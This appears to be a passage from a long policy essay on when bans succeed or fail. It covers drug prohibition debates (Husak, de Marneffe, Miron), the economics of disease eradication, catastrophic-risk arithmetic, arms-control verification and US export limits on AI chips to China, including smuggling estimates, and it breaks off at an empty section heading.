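Harm to users and enjoyment by users are hard to separate, and an analyst can easily count the harm twice. Suppose a drug gives a user $100 worth of enjoyment, costs $30 and does $40 of damage to the user's health, as the user expected. The user gains $30. An analyst who subtracts the damage again from that gain will wrongly report a loss of $10. But if the true damage is $90, the user has overlooked $50 of it and ends up $20 worse off, so a ban that prevented the purchase would help the user.

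Economists call the overlooked $50 an internality, by analogy with externalities, which are costs to other people. The legal scholar Donohue notes that a libertarian might deny that internalities are relevant, or even that they exist. According to *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg allowed the law to prevent people from harming themselves only when their choice was less than substantially voluntary. On his view, the internality might count for a confused adolescent but not for an informed adult.

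De Marneffe was more willing to restrict people's liberty for their own good, but he based his case for banning heroin on the benefits to young people and judged that the benefits to mature adults did not justify a ban. Grill found it strange to separate the two groups' benefits, because protecting adults could add to the case for a ban even if it isn't a sufficient reason for one.

In *Prohibition Harms the Weakest* (2016), Miron argued that irrational drug use strengthens the case against prohibition. Careful users avoid dirty needles, test a small dose first or switch to alcohol, while careless users keep buying from criminals and suffer most of the arrests, poisonings and infections. If the ban mainly deters careful users, it takes away their enjoyment and endangers the careless users it is supposed to protect.

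Miron admitted he had no hard data on who is deterred, and there is some evidence against him. Even addicts buy less when prices rise. People who heavily discount the future may ignore an illness twenty years away but still notice that a dose costs twice as much today. A ban could therefore help some of them by raising the price, although those who kept buying would face the dangers Miron described.

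In *Rethinking America's Illegal Drug Policy* (2011), Donohue, Ewing and Peloquin identified a different problem with punishing people for their own good. The threat of prison is unlikely to deter addicts who cannot control their behaviour, and they hardly deserve to be imprisoned. But if addicts can control their behaviour, and most eventually recover, then trying a drug is less disastrous than prohibitionists suggest. The argument is weaker for people who have never used drugs, since they can still choose whether to start. A threat might deter them even if it would have no effect once they were addicted.

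### Harm to offenders

Bentham counted the suffering of offenders and their families as a cost of punishment. Cohen and Glod argue in *Bars Are Bad for You* that anyone who supports drug laws for the users' own good has a special reason to count it. A law that imprisons people to stop them from harming themselves may easily do them more harm than the drug would. Prisoners lose income, contact with their families and often their chance of a good job, and their children lose a parent. In 2012, American state and federal prisons held 309,100 people for drug offences.

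Cohen and Glod add that prison is unnecessary for users who want to quit and useless for those who don't. An experiment in Honolulu suggests this is too simple. Donohue and colleagues report that offenders on probation who faced a short but immediate stay in jail for breaking the rules were 72 percent less likely to test positive for drugs and 55 percent less likely to be arrested for a new crime. Those results support brief, predictable punishment but not long sentences.

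Punishment may also deter people who never go to prison. Cohen and Glod count this deterrence as a benefit of drug laws but assert, without measuring it, that the costs are far greater. Their conclusion is plausible for a law that imprisons many users and deters few, but it becomes much less plausible as the number of people deterred grows relative to the number imprisoned.

How much offenders suffer also depends on the penalties, which a government can change without repealing the ban. The legal scholar Andrew Koppelman, quoted in a hostile Mises Institute review, notes that drinking fell by a third to a half during Prohibition, though the government spent almost nothing on enforcement. Like the evidence on drug prices, his example counts against mass imprisonment more than against the ban itself.

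### Harm abroad

The United States bans cocaine partly to protect Americans, but people in Colombia, Peru and Mexico suffer much of the violence and corruption of the illegal trade. Miron counts this as a cost of American policy. An official who considers only American interests would leave it out.

De Marneffe acknowledged that drug lords had inflicted terrible violence in Colombia and Afghanistan. He proposed combining prohibition with other programmes, such as aid to make poor countries less dependent on the drug trade. The Mises Review replied that a supporter of legalisation could just as easily promise programmes for adolescents at risk. That reply is fair, because comparing prohibition with added programmes to legalisation without them does little to help a government choose between the two.

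Harm abroad is also a problem for the burdens principle. A Colombian murdered by traffickers bears a far worse burden than an American adolescent who loses a decade to heroin. De Marneffe could say that the traffickers impose that burden, while the American government only fails to prevent it. But American officials know that the ban makes the trade lucrative for criminals, so he would need to explain why those officials are not partly responsible for the violence they can foresee.

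Governments may owe more to their own citizens than to foreigners. This would justify giving harm abroad less weight, but would hardly justify ignoring it. In the worked example, the ban passes if a unit of harm to a foreigner counts for less than three-quarters of a unit of harm at home. The Taliban's opium ban raises the reverse question, since Afghan farmers bore the cost while many of the possible benefits were for heroin users abroad.

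### Husak's case against punishment

Husak thinks that debates about drugs start from the wrong question. Husak, in *Drugs and Rights*, his 1992 book, complained that supporters and opponents of prohibition both ask whether drugs cause more harm than drug laws. He wanted to ask first whether punishing drug users violates their moral rights. His argument has four steps:

1. The state may punish people only if they deserve it, and only for a compelling reason.
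2. The usual reasons for punishing drug users are to protect their health, protect children, prevent crime and condemn immorality.
3. None of these reasons shows that people deserve punishment merely for using a drug.
4. Because the state has to justify punishment, it must stop punishing them.

A fall in drug use would not answer this argument. In *Reasons to Decriminalize* (2005), Husak said he would have many reasons to oppose prohibition even if it could be made to work. But he explained in the first chapter of *For Drug Legalization*, his half of the 2005 book, that decriminalising use would still let the state tax drugs, warn people about them and punish anyone who drove while intoxicated, and would leave open whether to punish sellers.

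On health, Husak compared about 25,000 deaths a year from illegal drugs with more than 100,000 from alcohol and more than 400,000 from tobacco. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should recreational drug use be decriminalised?* (2012) points out that someone could respond by banning alcohol and tobacco. Husak's figures are also out of date. Fentanyl and similar drugs alone killed more than 70,000 Americans in 2023, which weakens the comparison, though some of those people died because illegal sellers had disguised what was in the dose.

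Husak (2018), in *Thoughts on Drug Policy, Public Health, and Crime*, considered crime the most promising reason for punishing drug users. He tested it against about two decades in New York City, during which the rates of seven serious crimes fell by 63 to 94 percent while the use of hard drugs stayed roughly stable. Drug-related violence fell by more than 90 percent, perhaps because sales moved from street markets to private meetings arranged by phone. Widespread drug use therefore need not produce a great deal of violence, though it may still cause some. Husak conceded that crime might have fallen further if fewer people had used drugs.

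The first step is the most open to objection. Grill observed that Husak gave no argument for it and called it too obvious for anyone to dispute. But people who think the purpose of punishment is deterrence do dispute it. De Marneffe gave the example of a law against owning high-powered military weapons. A careful owner may never hurt anyone, but a government may need to punish all owners to protect the public.

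Husak accepts some laws against dangerous conduct that has not yet done harm, so he could reply that the gun owner deserves punishment for creating an unjustified risk. But then a parent who uses heroin might deserve punishment for the same reason, depending on how great the risk is, so Husak still needs evidence about harm. His principle does exclude some punishments that simply adding up costs and benefits would allow, such as imprisoning a harmless user to frighten others.

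Grill also asked why Husak would judge the sale of drugs by harm reduction. If only people who deserve punishment should be punished, Husak must explain why selling a drug to a willing adult deserves punishment. Husak later wrote that markets are public institutions, so costs and benefits matter more there than in private use. That difference may justify regulating the market, but it does not explain why a seller deserves prison.

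De Marneffe has since defended a similar distinction by appeal to rights. *Self-Sovereignty, Drugs, and Prostitution* (2023) argues that people have a right to control their own minds and bodies, which is violated by a ban on using drugs but not by a ban on commercial supply. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, writing about *The Legalization of Drugs*, had already noticed that the book's two debaters agreed that nobody should go to prison just for using drugs. In practice, they disagreed mostly about suppliers.

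Freedom can also be an argument for a ban. *The Case for Prohibiting Vice* (Lehman, 2026) argues that addictive products suppress people's freedom by weakening their ability to govern themselves. *Kantian Perspectives on Drug Use and Drug Criminalization* (Johnstad, 2026) accepts that dependence limits personal sovereignty but notes that some people believe moderate use increases theirs. Lehman's argument is strongest for bans on selling highly addictive products and weaker for imprisoning users, because prison takes away far more freedom than most drug habits do.

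### Bans that express condemnation

Some people would keep a ban even if it prevented very little, because they want the law to condemn what is wrong. *Baseness, for the Base*, an essay from the Intercollegiate Studies Institute, a conservative educational organisation, argues against legalising marijuana on roughly these grounds. It says that the law's inability to do everything is no reason for it to do nothing, and that marijuana would remain an evil even if legalisation were necessary.

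Condemning drug use through a ban may change behaviour, since some people avoid drugs out of respect for the law. Any harm this prevents counts as a benefit. Condemning a wrong may also be valuable even if nobody changes their behaviour. In that case a ban can be right although it fails the any-reduction standard, and evidence about drug use cannot refute this argument for it.

Husak replies that a government doesn't approve of everything it declines to punish. Almost everyone thinks it is wrong to lie to a friend, but nobody proposes making it a crime. Philosophical Disquisitions finds this reply slightly disingenuous, because removing an existing penalty does send a signal. People may reasonably infer something from the repeal of a drug law that they would never infer from the absence of a law against lying.

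That concern is a reason to explain a repeal carefully, but a poor reason to keep punishing people, because a government can also express disapproval through taxes, warnings and education. A ban may even send the wrong message. Miron argues that when millions of people openly break a law, everyone learns that "laws are for suckers". Someone who values condemnation for its own sake could accept all this and still insist that only punishment condemns a serious wrong strongly enough. But they must then show that using the drug is a serious wrong, which Husak denies.

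Like Harcourt, Lehman thinks rival claims about harm cannot settle whether to ban a vice. He calls such disputes "intrinsically undecidable" because adding up harms always requires value judgments. This goes too far, since he himself cites research finding that legal sports betting increased bankruptcies by 25 to 30 percent, which should matter to people with very different values.

### Who has to prove the case?

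When the evidence is too weak to settle whether a ban is worth its costs, the decision depends on who has to prove their case and to what standard. Suppose a ban's net effect could be anything from 4,000 units of harm to 6,000 units of benefit, with every value equally likely. The average is a benefit of 1,000 units, so someone who wanted the best expected result would keep the ban. So would someone who required its supporters to show that it probably does more good than harm, since the chance of that is 60 percent. Under a standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt, the ban would fail if its supporters had to prove that it does good, but survive if its opponents had to prove that it does harm.

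Husak puts the burden on the state because punishment is degrading and dangerous. He calls decriminalisation the default when no reasonable solution exists. Miron likewise requires supporters of prohibition to produce evidence that its benefits exceed its costs. By contrast, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court let the legislature choose in its cannabis case while the evidence was inconclusive.

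Husak gives a good reason to place a heavy burden of proof on laws that imprison people, but it gives little support for placing an equally heavy burden on a tax or an age limit. Even for prison, a demanding standard of proof protects users from unjustified punishment, but if the ban works, other people will suffer preventable harm while researchers look for proof. In *Liberal Neutrality, Autonomy, and Drug Prohibitions*, Husak also acknowledged that defeating the known arguments for punishing users does not prove that no better argument exists, so his conclusion is provisional.

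Donohue and colleagues stress that keeping an existing law is itself a choice, which governments have to make on inadequate evidence. They judged that American policy probably did not minimise the total cost of either marijuana or cocaine, though they could not say with confidence how much legalisation would increase use.

If reformers must prove that legalisation is safe before any government may try it, they can never succeed, because there is no legal market to observe. Husak suggested trying several kinds of legalisation to collect data. Grill imagined government shops that would open only from eight to ten on Monday mornings and serve only sober customers. A trial in one region could show how many more people used the drug and how many fewer died from contaminated supplies, as long as researchers also counted customers from other regions.

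## When is anything short of eradication a failure?

People often answer the claim that bans don't work by pointing to murder. Every country forbids it and people still commit it, yet hardly anyone calls the law a failure. Brewminate (2026) makes a similar argument against opponents of universal background checks in the US, who say that criminals would buy guns illegally anyway. It replies that nobody would legalise rape just because rapists ignore the law. It also argues that a law can stop some people without stopping everyone, since many gun sellers would refuse to break it and not every killer plans ahead.

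If every ban that left some of the activity in place had failed, laws against murder would have failed too, so anyone who thinks those laws succeed must reject eradication as a general test. A few people instead accept that the laws fail. *Generalizing the prohibition argument*, a post on an online forum, says that bans on murder, rape and robbery don't work either. But they still need to distinguish a law that prevents most murders from one that prevents none, and the eradication standard counts both as failures.

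The comparison doesn't rebut a critic who applies the net-benefit standard. In *the political economy of guns 23* (2018), a philosopher accepts that gun bans would affect the availability of guns, but doubts that they would do so in "socially desirable ways". Laws against murder easily meet that objection because they deprive people of nothing that most of us would count as a benefit, and witnesses and victims' families usually help the police. A drug ban takes enjoyment away from willing buyers and creates a black market. The police also have to search for offences themselves, because neither the buyer nor the seller will complain. Someone can therefore support laws against murder and oppose drug prohibition, even if both prevent the same share of offences.

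The comparison also does not settle whether eradication is the right standard for particular activities. Preventing the last few acts sometimes matters far more than preventing the rest, because ending the activity would make enforcement unnecessary or because a single act could do enormous damage.

### The gain from ending a disease

Public health officials have precise terms for different degrees of success. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, sets out the definitions from a 1997 workshop:

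| Term | Result | Where | Must protective measures continue? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Less disease, down to a locally acceptable level | Locally | Yes | Diarrhoeal diseases |
| Elimination of a disease | No new cases | A defined area | Yes | Tetanus in newborns |
| Elimination of an infection | No new infections | A defined area | Yes | Measles, polio |
| Eradication | No new infections, permanently | Worldwide | No | Smallpox |
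| Extinction | The infectious agent no longer exists, even in laboratories | Everywhere | No | None |

A country that has eliminated measles must keep vaccinating because a traveller can bring the virus back, but after eradication every country can stop. Barrett, in *Eradication versus control*, calls the saving a dividend. Suppose the world spends $10 million a year on a vaccine that prevents all but 100 cases of a disease, and that spending another $50 million once would eradicate it. At a discount rate of 3 percent, spending $10 million a year forever costs about $333 million in today's money (10 ÷ 0.03). Eradication would therefore save about $283 million net, even if the last 100 cases a year did no harm.

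Smallpox shows how large the gain from eradication can be. Barrett put the cost of the international campaign at about $100 million over roughly ten years, beyond what countries already spent on control. Eradication saved the world about $1.35 billion a year in illness, deaths and vaccinations. At a 3 percent discount rate, that saving is worth $45 billion, or 450 times the cost. The United States had already eliminated smallpox at home, but it still saved about $150 million a year by ending vaccination.

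*Optimal disease eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) showed mathematically that if eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, and never a high vaccination rate kept up indefinitely. A government that vaccinates nearly everyone forever pays almost the full price of eradication every year but never gets the savings from being able to stop. A programme that prevents 95 percent of cases could therefore be a worse choice than one that prevents 50 percent or one that prevents them all.

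The argument depends on eradication being feasible, and the last cases are usually the hardest to prevent. *From cervical cancer elimination to eradication of vaccine-type human papillomavirus* cites estimates that vaccinating hard-to-reach children against measles would cost about $38 per child in Bangladesh and $27 in Ethiopia, compared with about $1 before the programme expanded. Guinea worm, a parasite that people catch from drinking water, was down to 25 cases in 2016. *The cost-effectiveness of an eradication programme in the end game* (Fitzpatrick, Sankara and colleagues, 2017) reports that the cost per case was by then higher than ever. Under the any-reduction standard, spending so much on the last cases would look like a poor use of money. It looks better as the final payment on an investment in eradication, provided that the campaign succeeds.

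Polio is the hard case. Memish and Ahmed (2026), in *To end polio, we must reach children still being missed*, report that cases of wild polio have fallen by more than 99 percent since 1988. But Afghanistan had already recorded 42 cases in 2026, up from 21 in all of 2025, while Pakistan's count had fallen from 31 to 7. Ahmed directs the World Health Organization's polio programme, so he has a stake in presenting the goal as close. Arab News' *Ending polio still possible as funding cut by 30 percent* (2025) reports that the campaign missed its first deadline in 2000 and that some experts doubt eradication is possible, partly because many infected people have no symptoms. In 2004 Barrett cited an estimate that the world would save $1.5 billion a year once it could stop vaccinating. More than twenty years later, the campaign has spared many children from paralysis but has not yet produced that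 saving.

One country can also prevent eradication. Success depends on the place with the worst conditions, which Barrett in 2004 thought might be the Nigerian state of Kano. If every country would gain by eliminating the disease once all the others had done so, each needs only an assurance that the others will act. But the last country may find that eliminating the disease costs more than it would gain, even though the world would benefit. Other countries must then pay it or compel it to act. Smallpox was an easier case, because the United States would have gained even if it had paid the campaign's entire international budget.

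Few bans can produce this kind of dividend, because people can resume a banned activity whenever they choose. A country that went a year without a murder would still need its murder law and its detectives. After the Taliban had almost ended poppy growing in Afghanistan, they still had to enforce the ban, and farmers planted far more poppies in 2026. In Dowdle's terms, the ban had come close to elimination but not to eradication. A ban could bring the same saving as the end of smallpox only if people lost the ability or the wish to start again.

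### When one disaster is enough

The last few acts also matter if any one of them could cause a disaster that nobody can undo. Suppose that people make n attempts at something dangerous, and that each has a probability p of causing a disaster. An attempt then passes safely with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them pass safely is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The chance of at least one disaster is whatever remains:

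P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose a ban prevents 90 percent of the attempts, reducing them from 20 to 2. How much this helps depends on p:

| Chance of disaster per attempt (p) | P with 20 attempts | P with 2 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 19% |
| 0.5 | Nearly 100% | 75% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When p is small, P is roughly n times p, so preventing nine-tenths of the attempts removes about nine-tenths of the risk. When p is large, nearly all the benefit comes from preventing the last few attempts. At p = 0.5, cutting the attempts from 20 to 19 lowers the risk by about one in a million, while cutting them from one to zero lowers it by 50 percentage points. At p = 1, the ban lowers the risk only if it prevents every attempt.

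Klotz (2015) applied this kind of calculation to laboratories that study dangerous viruses, where a worker who catches a virus without noticing can carry it out of the building. Using American government data, Klotz estimated the chance of such an escape at 0.2 percent per laboratory per year. Over ten years, that gives a 2 percent chance of at least one escape from a single laboratory and a 45 percent chance from 30 of them. Closing 29 of the 30 would therefore remove most of the risk, because the chance of an escape from any one laboratory is small.

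The result depends heavily on each laboratory's annual chance of an escape, which nobody knows well. When Klotz used a chance of one in a million, taken from a virologist's more optimistic analysis, the risk of at least one escape from 30 laboratories over ten years fell from 45 percent to 0.03 percent. An escape might not start a pandemic, so the chance of a pandemic is lower than the chance of an escape.

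*Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could justify claims that their AI systems are safe, calls the formula above naive because developers may notice a failed attempt and respond. Suppose each attempt has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster and a 30 percent chance of failing and being noticed, and the authorities prevent all further attempts once a failure is noticed. The risk from 20 attempts is then 25 percent instead of 88 percent, because someone will probably notice a failure before a disaster happens. Cutting the attempts to 2 lowers the risk further, to 16 percent. But if p is close to 1, there will probably be no failed attempt to learn from.

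Uncertainty about p can have the opposite effect. A new technology might be either always disastrous or completely safe, with a 50 percent chance of each. The average p is 0.5, but the attempts are not independent, because if one is disastrous they all are. The chance of disaster is 50 percent whether people try it once or twenty times, so a ban that prevents 19 of 20 attempts achieves nothing unless it delays the first one.

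### What a delay is worth

The formula counts attempts without asking when they happen. Even if p = 1, a ban that makes attempts rarer can postpone the disaster. Suppose that each year there is a 50 percent chance that somebody makes a disastrous attempt, and that a ban cuts this to 5 percent. If the yearly chance is h and never changes, the expected wait T satisfies

T = 1 + (1 − h) × T, so T = 1 ÷ h.

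If the probability of a disaster is h each year, the expected wait for one is 1/h years. The ban lowers h from 0.5 to 0.05, which lengthens the expected wait from 2 years to 20.

An extra 18 years of life is valuable in itself, particularly if the disaster would kill many people. Delay can also make the disaster avoidable. Suppose researchers will find a way to make the activity safe after ten years. A ban that cuts the yearly risk from 50 percent to 5 percent raises the chance of getting through those ten years without a disaster from about 0.1 percent (0.5¹⁰) to about 60 percent (0.95¹⁰), even though a substantial risk remains each year.

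If nothing improves, the gain is only temporary. With a yearly risk of 5 percent, the chance of getting through a century is less than 1 percent. People also lose whatever benefits the activity would have brought during the delay. Whether a ban of this kind passes the net-benefit standard with only a modest reduction in risk can therefore depend on how well people use the time. Anyone who defends an imperfect ban because it gains time, including a ban on superintelligence, should be able to say what the time is for.

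### Catching cheats in time

Governments that negotiate arms treaties have long accepted that they can't catch every violation. The US Congressional Research Service's 2011 report *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* says that no treaty is "100% verifiable". In the 1970s, American officials called a treaty adequately verifiable if they were highly confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset any threat. The Reagan administration considered this too lax and wanted "effective" verification, which would also catch smaller violations that called for a political response. But the two standards turned out to be much the same when officials defended treaties before the Senate.

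The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF) is the most telling example because it was an outright ban. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of this type. In a speech that December, Paul Nitze, President Reagan's adviser on arms control, admitted that the Soviets might still hide a missile. He said that only inspections at any time and place, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and the United States didn't want Soviet inspectors to have that right on American soil. But he argued that the Soviets could not keep a militarily significant force, because they could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being noticed. A declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), contains the speech. Belcher (1988), in *INF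 Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported that Nitze told senators much the same the following month.

Under this standard, a treaty's success depends on how quickly a violation becomes dangerous. Suppose that 50 secret missiles would threaten the other side, that inspectors would take two years to discover a secret programme, and that an effective response would take another year. At 10 missiles a year, the cheating country will have 30 by the time the response is ready, so verification is adequate. At 40 a year, it will have 120, so verification is inadequate even though the inspectors discover the programme just as quickly.

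A cheat who must complete several steps gives inspectors several chances. *SALT II* (Milburn and Watman, 1979), a paper on an earlier arms treaty, pointed out that a new Soviet weapon would have to go through development, testing, production and deployment. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of noticing each stage, the chance of missing all four would be about 6 percent (0.5⁴). This is the same formula as for repeated attempts, except that the cheat needs every attempt at concealment to succeed. The figure assumes that the stages are independent, but a country that is good at hiding its factories may also be good at hiding its tests, so the true chance of missing everything could be higher. Milburn and Watman defined adequate verification as a chance of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation, so the threat of detection might work even if the inspectors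 never caught anyone.

Detection is useful only if somebody acts on it. The Congressional Research Service notes that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States not to respond to Soviet violations because it lacked either the military capability or the political will.

The standard is also much harder to meet for harms that need only one act. A single hidden missile was tolerable because it did not amount to a usable force. If one attempt could cause a disaster, even the first violation is significant, so inspectors have to find it during the preparations. They can do that if the preparations are large and slow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that physical inspections of data centres could often make up for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control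 to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) is less hopeful, arguing that arms inspectors rely on physical measurements any trained expert can check, and that nothing comparable can detect in advance the harm an AI system might do. Both papers can be right, because it may be easier to find out whether a country is training a large model than to establish what the model will do.

### Targets that nobody can reach

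In June 1998 the UN General Assembly held a special session on drugs under the slogan "A drug-free world: we can do it!" Governments set a ten-year target for drug crops at the session. They missed it, and in 2009 they set a similar one for 2019. If success means a drug-free world, every drug policy has failed, including any that saved thousands of lives.

As Caulkins and Reuter pointed out, the goal of a drug-free world doesn't help an official choose between programmes. Suppose three programmes cost the same and would reduce heroin use by 2, 5 and 10 percent. All three fail under the eradication standard, because none would produce a drug-free world. They would all pass if any reduction counted as success, so the official has to compare their net benefits to choose between them. Caulkins and Reuter also warned that pursuing an impossible goal takes resources from other uses. Prison cells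 that held drug offenders could have held violent criminals, and counsellors who treated cocaine users could have treated alcoholics.

Caulkins and Reuter accepted that ambitious targets can motivate people, and gave the example of President Kennedy's promise to put an astronaut on the moon by the end of the 1960s. They also thought pursuing zero defects may have been good business for manufacturers. But NASA could reach the moon, and a factory manager can usually trace a defect to its cause and correct it. A government has much less control over how many people want drugs, and Caulkins and Reuter compared some political goals to ordering the National Weather Service to increase the number of sunny days by 20 percent.

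Governments can set ambitious targets that still distinguish better policies from worse ones. The first American National Drug Control Strategy, published in 1989, set targets for reducing most of its measures of drug use by 10 percent in two years and 50 percent in ten. The Clinton administration later dropped the numbers, and Caulkins and Reuter think this made the goals rhetorical again. A numerical target can measure the wrong thing, but officials can tell whether a programme is moving towards it.

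Failure can also damage later efforts. Dowdle warned that an unsuccessful eradication campaign wastes money and undermines both its backers' credibility and health workers' confidence, and earlier campaigns against malaria, yellow fever and yaws had all failed. Yet a small chance of success can justify the attempt if the benefit is large enough. At a 3 percent discount rate, the $1.5 billion a year that Barrett expected from the end of polio vaccination is worth $50 billion. If finishing the campaign cost another $5 billion and success came soon, a 10 percent chance of success would be enough to break even, without counting the benefit of preventing paralysis in children. A drug-free world offers no comparable saving, because governments would have to keep enforcing the ban to stop the trade from returning.

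## Have limits on AI chip exports succeeded?

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and it has tightened, loosened and rewritten the rules ever since. Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces most of the changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to sell the most advanced chips to China |
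| October 2023 | The rules cover more chips, including some that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits |
| January to May 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement, and the Trump administration says it will not enforce it |
| April to July 2025 | Washington restricts the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia made for China, then relents |
| January 2026 | Washington begins to consider licences for the more powerful H200 case by case |
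| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence to ship to five more countries, or to supply data centres that rent a lot of computing power to Chinese companies |

According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the latest change targets Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which American officials regard as likely stops for chips on their way to China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt. The limit on renting, however, applies to data centres in any country. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the threshold at about 760 H100 chips, a very small cluster for an AI company. The US government had already drafted curbs on Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*, so those routes stayed open for another sixteen months.

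### What were the controls for?

American officials have given the controls several goals. The 2018 law behind them makes it American policy to restrict exports that would add significantly to another country's military potential. Two Democrats in Congress cited that law when they objected to H200 sales, according to Fox News' *Democrats warn Trump green-lighting Nvidia AI chip sales could boost China's military*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the controls, instead emphasized maintaining American technological superiority in its 2026 rule easing H200 sales, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Under that rule, a company may ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to American customers, which preserves a lead but doesn't deny China the chip.

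President Trump also justified the sales by saying they would reduce demand for Chinese chips and so keep American chipmakers ahead, according to Newsmax's *Lawmakers Press US on Nvidia H200 China Licenses* (2025). John Moolenaar, who leads a House of Representatives panel on China, wanted to let China buy only chips slightly better than those it could make in large numbers. He argued that American companies could then compete with Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, without enabling Chinese developers to build anything they could not build already, according to Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*.

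The same decision can meet one of these goals but not another. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved the sale of 879,000 H200s and similar chips to Chinese companies. Over 30 percent were for companies that the Pentagon lists as having links to China's military, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China*. These approvals look like a failure if the goal is to limit China's military potential, but they could still be a success if the goal is to take customers from Huawei while the United States keeps more chips for itself.

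### How many banned chips reached China?

The controls have failed by the eradication standard. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the country's compute. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put the smuggled share between about a fifth and more than half.

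Like researchers who study other illegal markets, Epoch had to infer total smuggling from the cases that came to light. It made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations alleged had left legal supply chains, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up nearly 90 percent of this. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. In the other, Megaspeed, a Singapore company, seemed to have about 50,000 fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported, though it denies diverting any to China.

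Epoch lowered the total to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raised it to allow for undiscovered smuggling. Suppose 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China. If investigators discover 80 percent of smuggling, the true total is about 190,000. If they discover 25 percent, it is 600,000, and at 10 percent it is 1.5 million. Epoch took 25 percent as its central guess, drawing partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, but nobody has measured the rate for chips.

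The other estimate started from dealers in China, who can sell the chips without breaking Chinese law. For 2024, Epoch multiplied plausible ranges for the number of dealers (38 to 150) and the number of chips per dealer (about 200 to 12,000 a year). It then added chips that buyers had imported without a dealer. This method gave a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with 530,000 for the first method. The agreement is reassuring, but both estimates relied on some of the same news reports. Averaging the two also produced a narrower range than either had alone, which could make the result look more certain than it is.

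Trade records support the view that smuggling is widespread. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Smuggling would explain the gap if exporters disguised the servers leaving Malaysia but importers declared them openly in China. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that in October 2026 Malaysian customs officers seized 30 servers that the exporter had allegedly declared as electronic components. Still, two countries' trade figures can disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap doesn't prove that $3.2 billion worth of chips crossed illegally.

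C4ADS (2026), a non-profit group that investigates illicit networks, looked for individual transactions and found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. These sums are much smaller than Epoch's estimate because C4ADS counted only chips listed by name in the available records. Its findings are better evidence of who buys the chips and how they reach China than of how many arrive.

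One recent case shows why the trade is hard to stop. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips, which are newer than the H200 and which the United States has not allowed China to buy, was found in a Shanghai data centre. The Taiwanese manufacturer traced the rack's serial numbers to a customer in Malaysia, who had received it legally in late 2025 and signed an agreement not to pass it on to restricted destinations. Malaysia has no specific law against re-exporting such chips, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Singapore prosecutes fraud by chip buyers but does not enforce American export controls. The United States therefore depends on exporters to check their customers and on governments that have their own laws and interests.

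### What did the rules allow?

Chinese companies also obtained much American computing power legally. They imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s, before the United States restricted the chip in April 2025. Until November 2026 they could also generally rent chips in foreign data centres, including models they were forbidden to import. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in October that rented capacity abroad would make up 24 percent of China's compute by the end of 2026 and 31 percent a year later, as UA.News' *US tightens oversight of remote access to AI chips* reports. About three-quarters of the rented capacity was in South-East Asia.

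The rules allowed this renting, so it was not evasion. A critic can reasonably say that Washington should have closed the gap sooner, but that is a criticism of the rule rather than of its enforcement. The distinction matters less under the any-reduction standard, since renting moves computing to another country without reducing it.

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips provide about a fifth of China's total compute. But rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones, so they make up a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that four Chinese companies had developed six leading models using Blackwell chips, which they could have obtained only by renting or smuggling.

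Renting above the threshold now requires a licence, and existing providers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. Large rentals without a licence after that date will be evidence of weak enforcement. ChinaTalk notes that the rule doesn't yet seem to cover data centres inside the United States, so some legal renting may continue.

Licensed sales have supplied China with far fewer chips than the approvals allow. Outlook India reports that roughly ten Chinese companies had permission to buy H200s by May 2026 but had received none. In July an official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, and Nvidia says it has since stopped them. Counting all 879,000 approved chips in China's total would therefore greatly overstate its supply.

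### How much less compute does China have?

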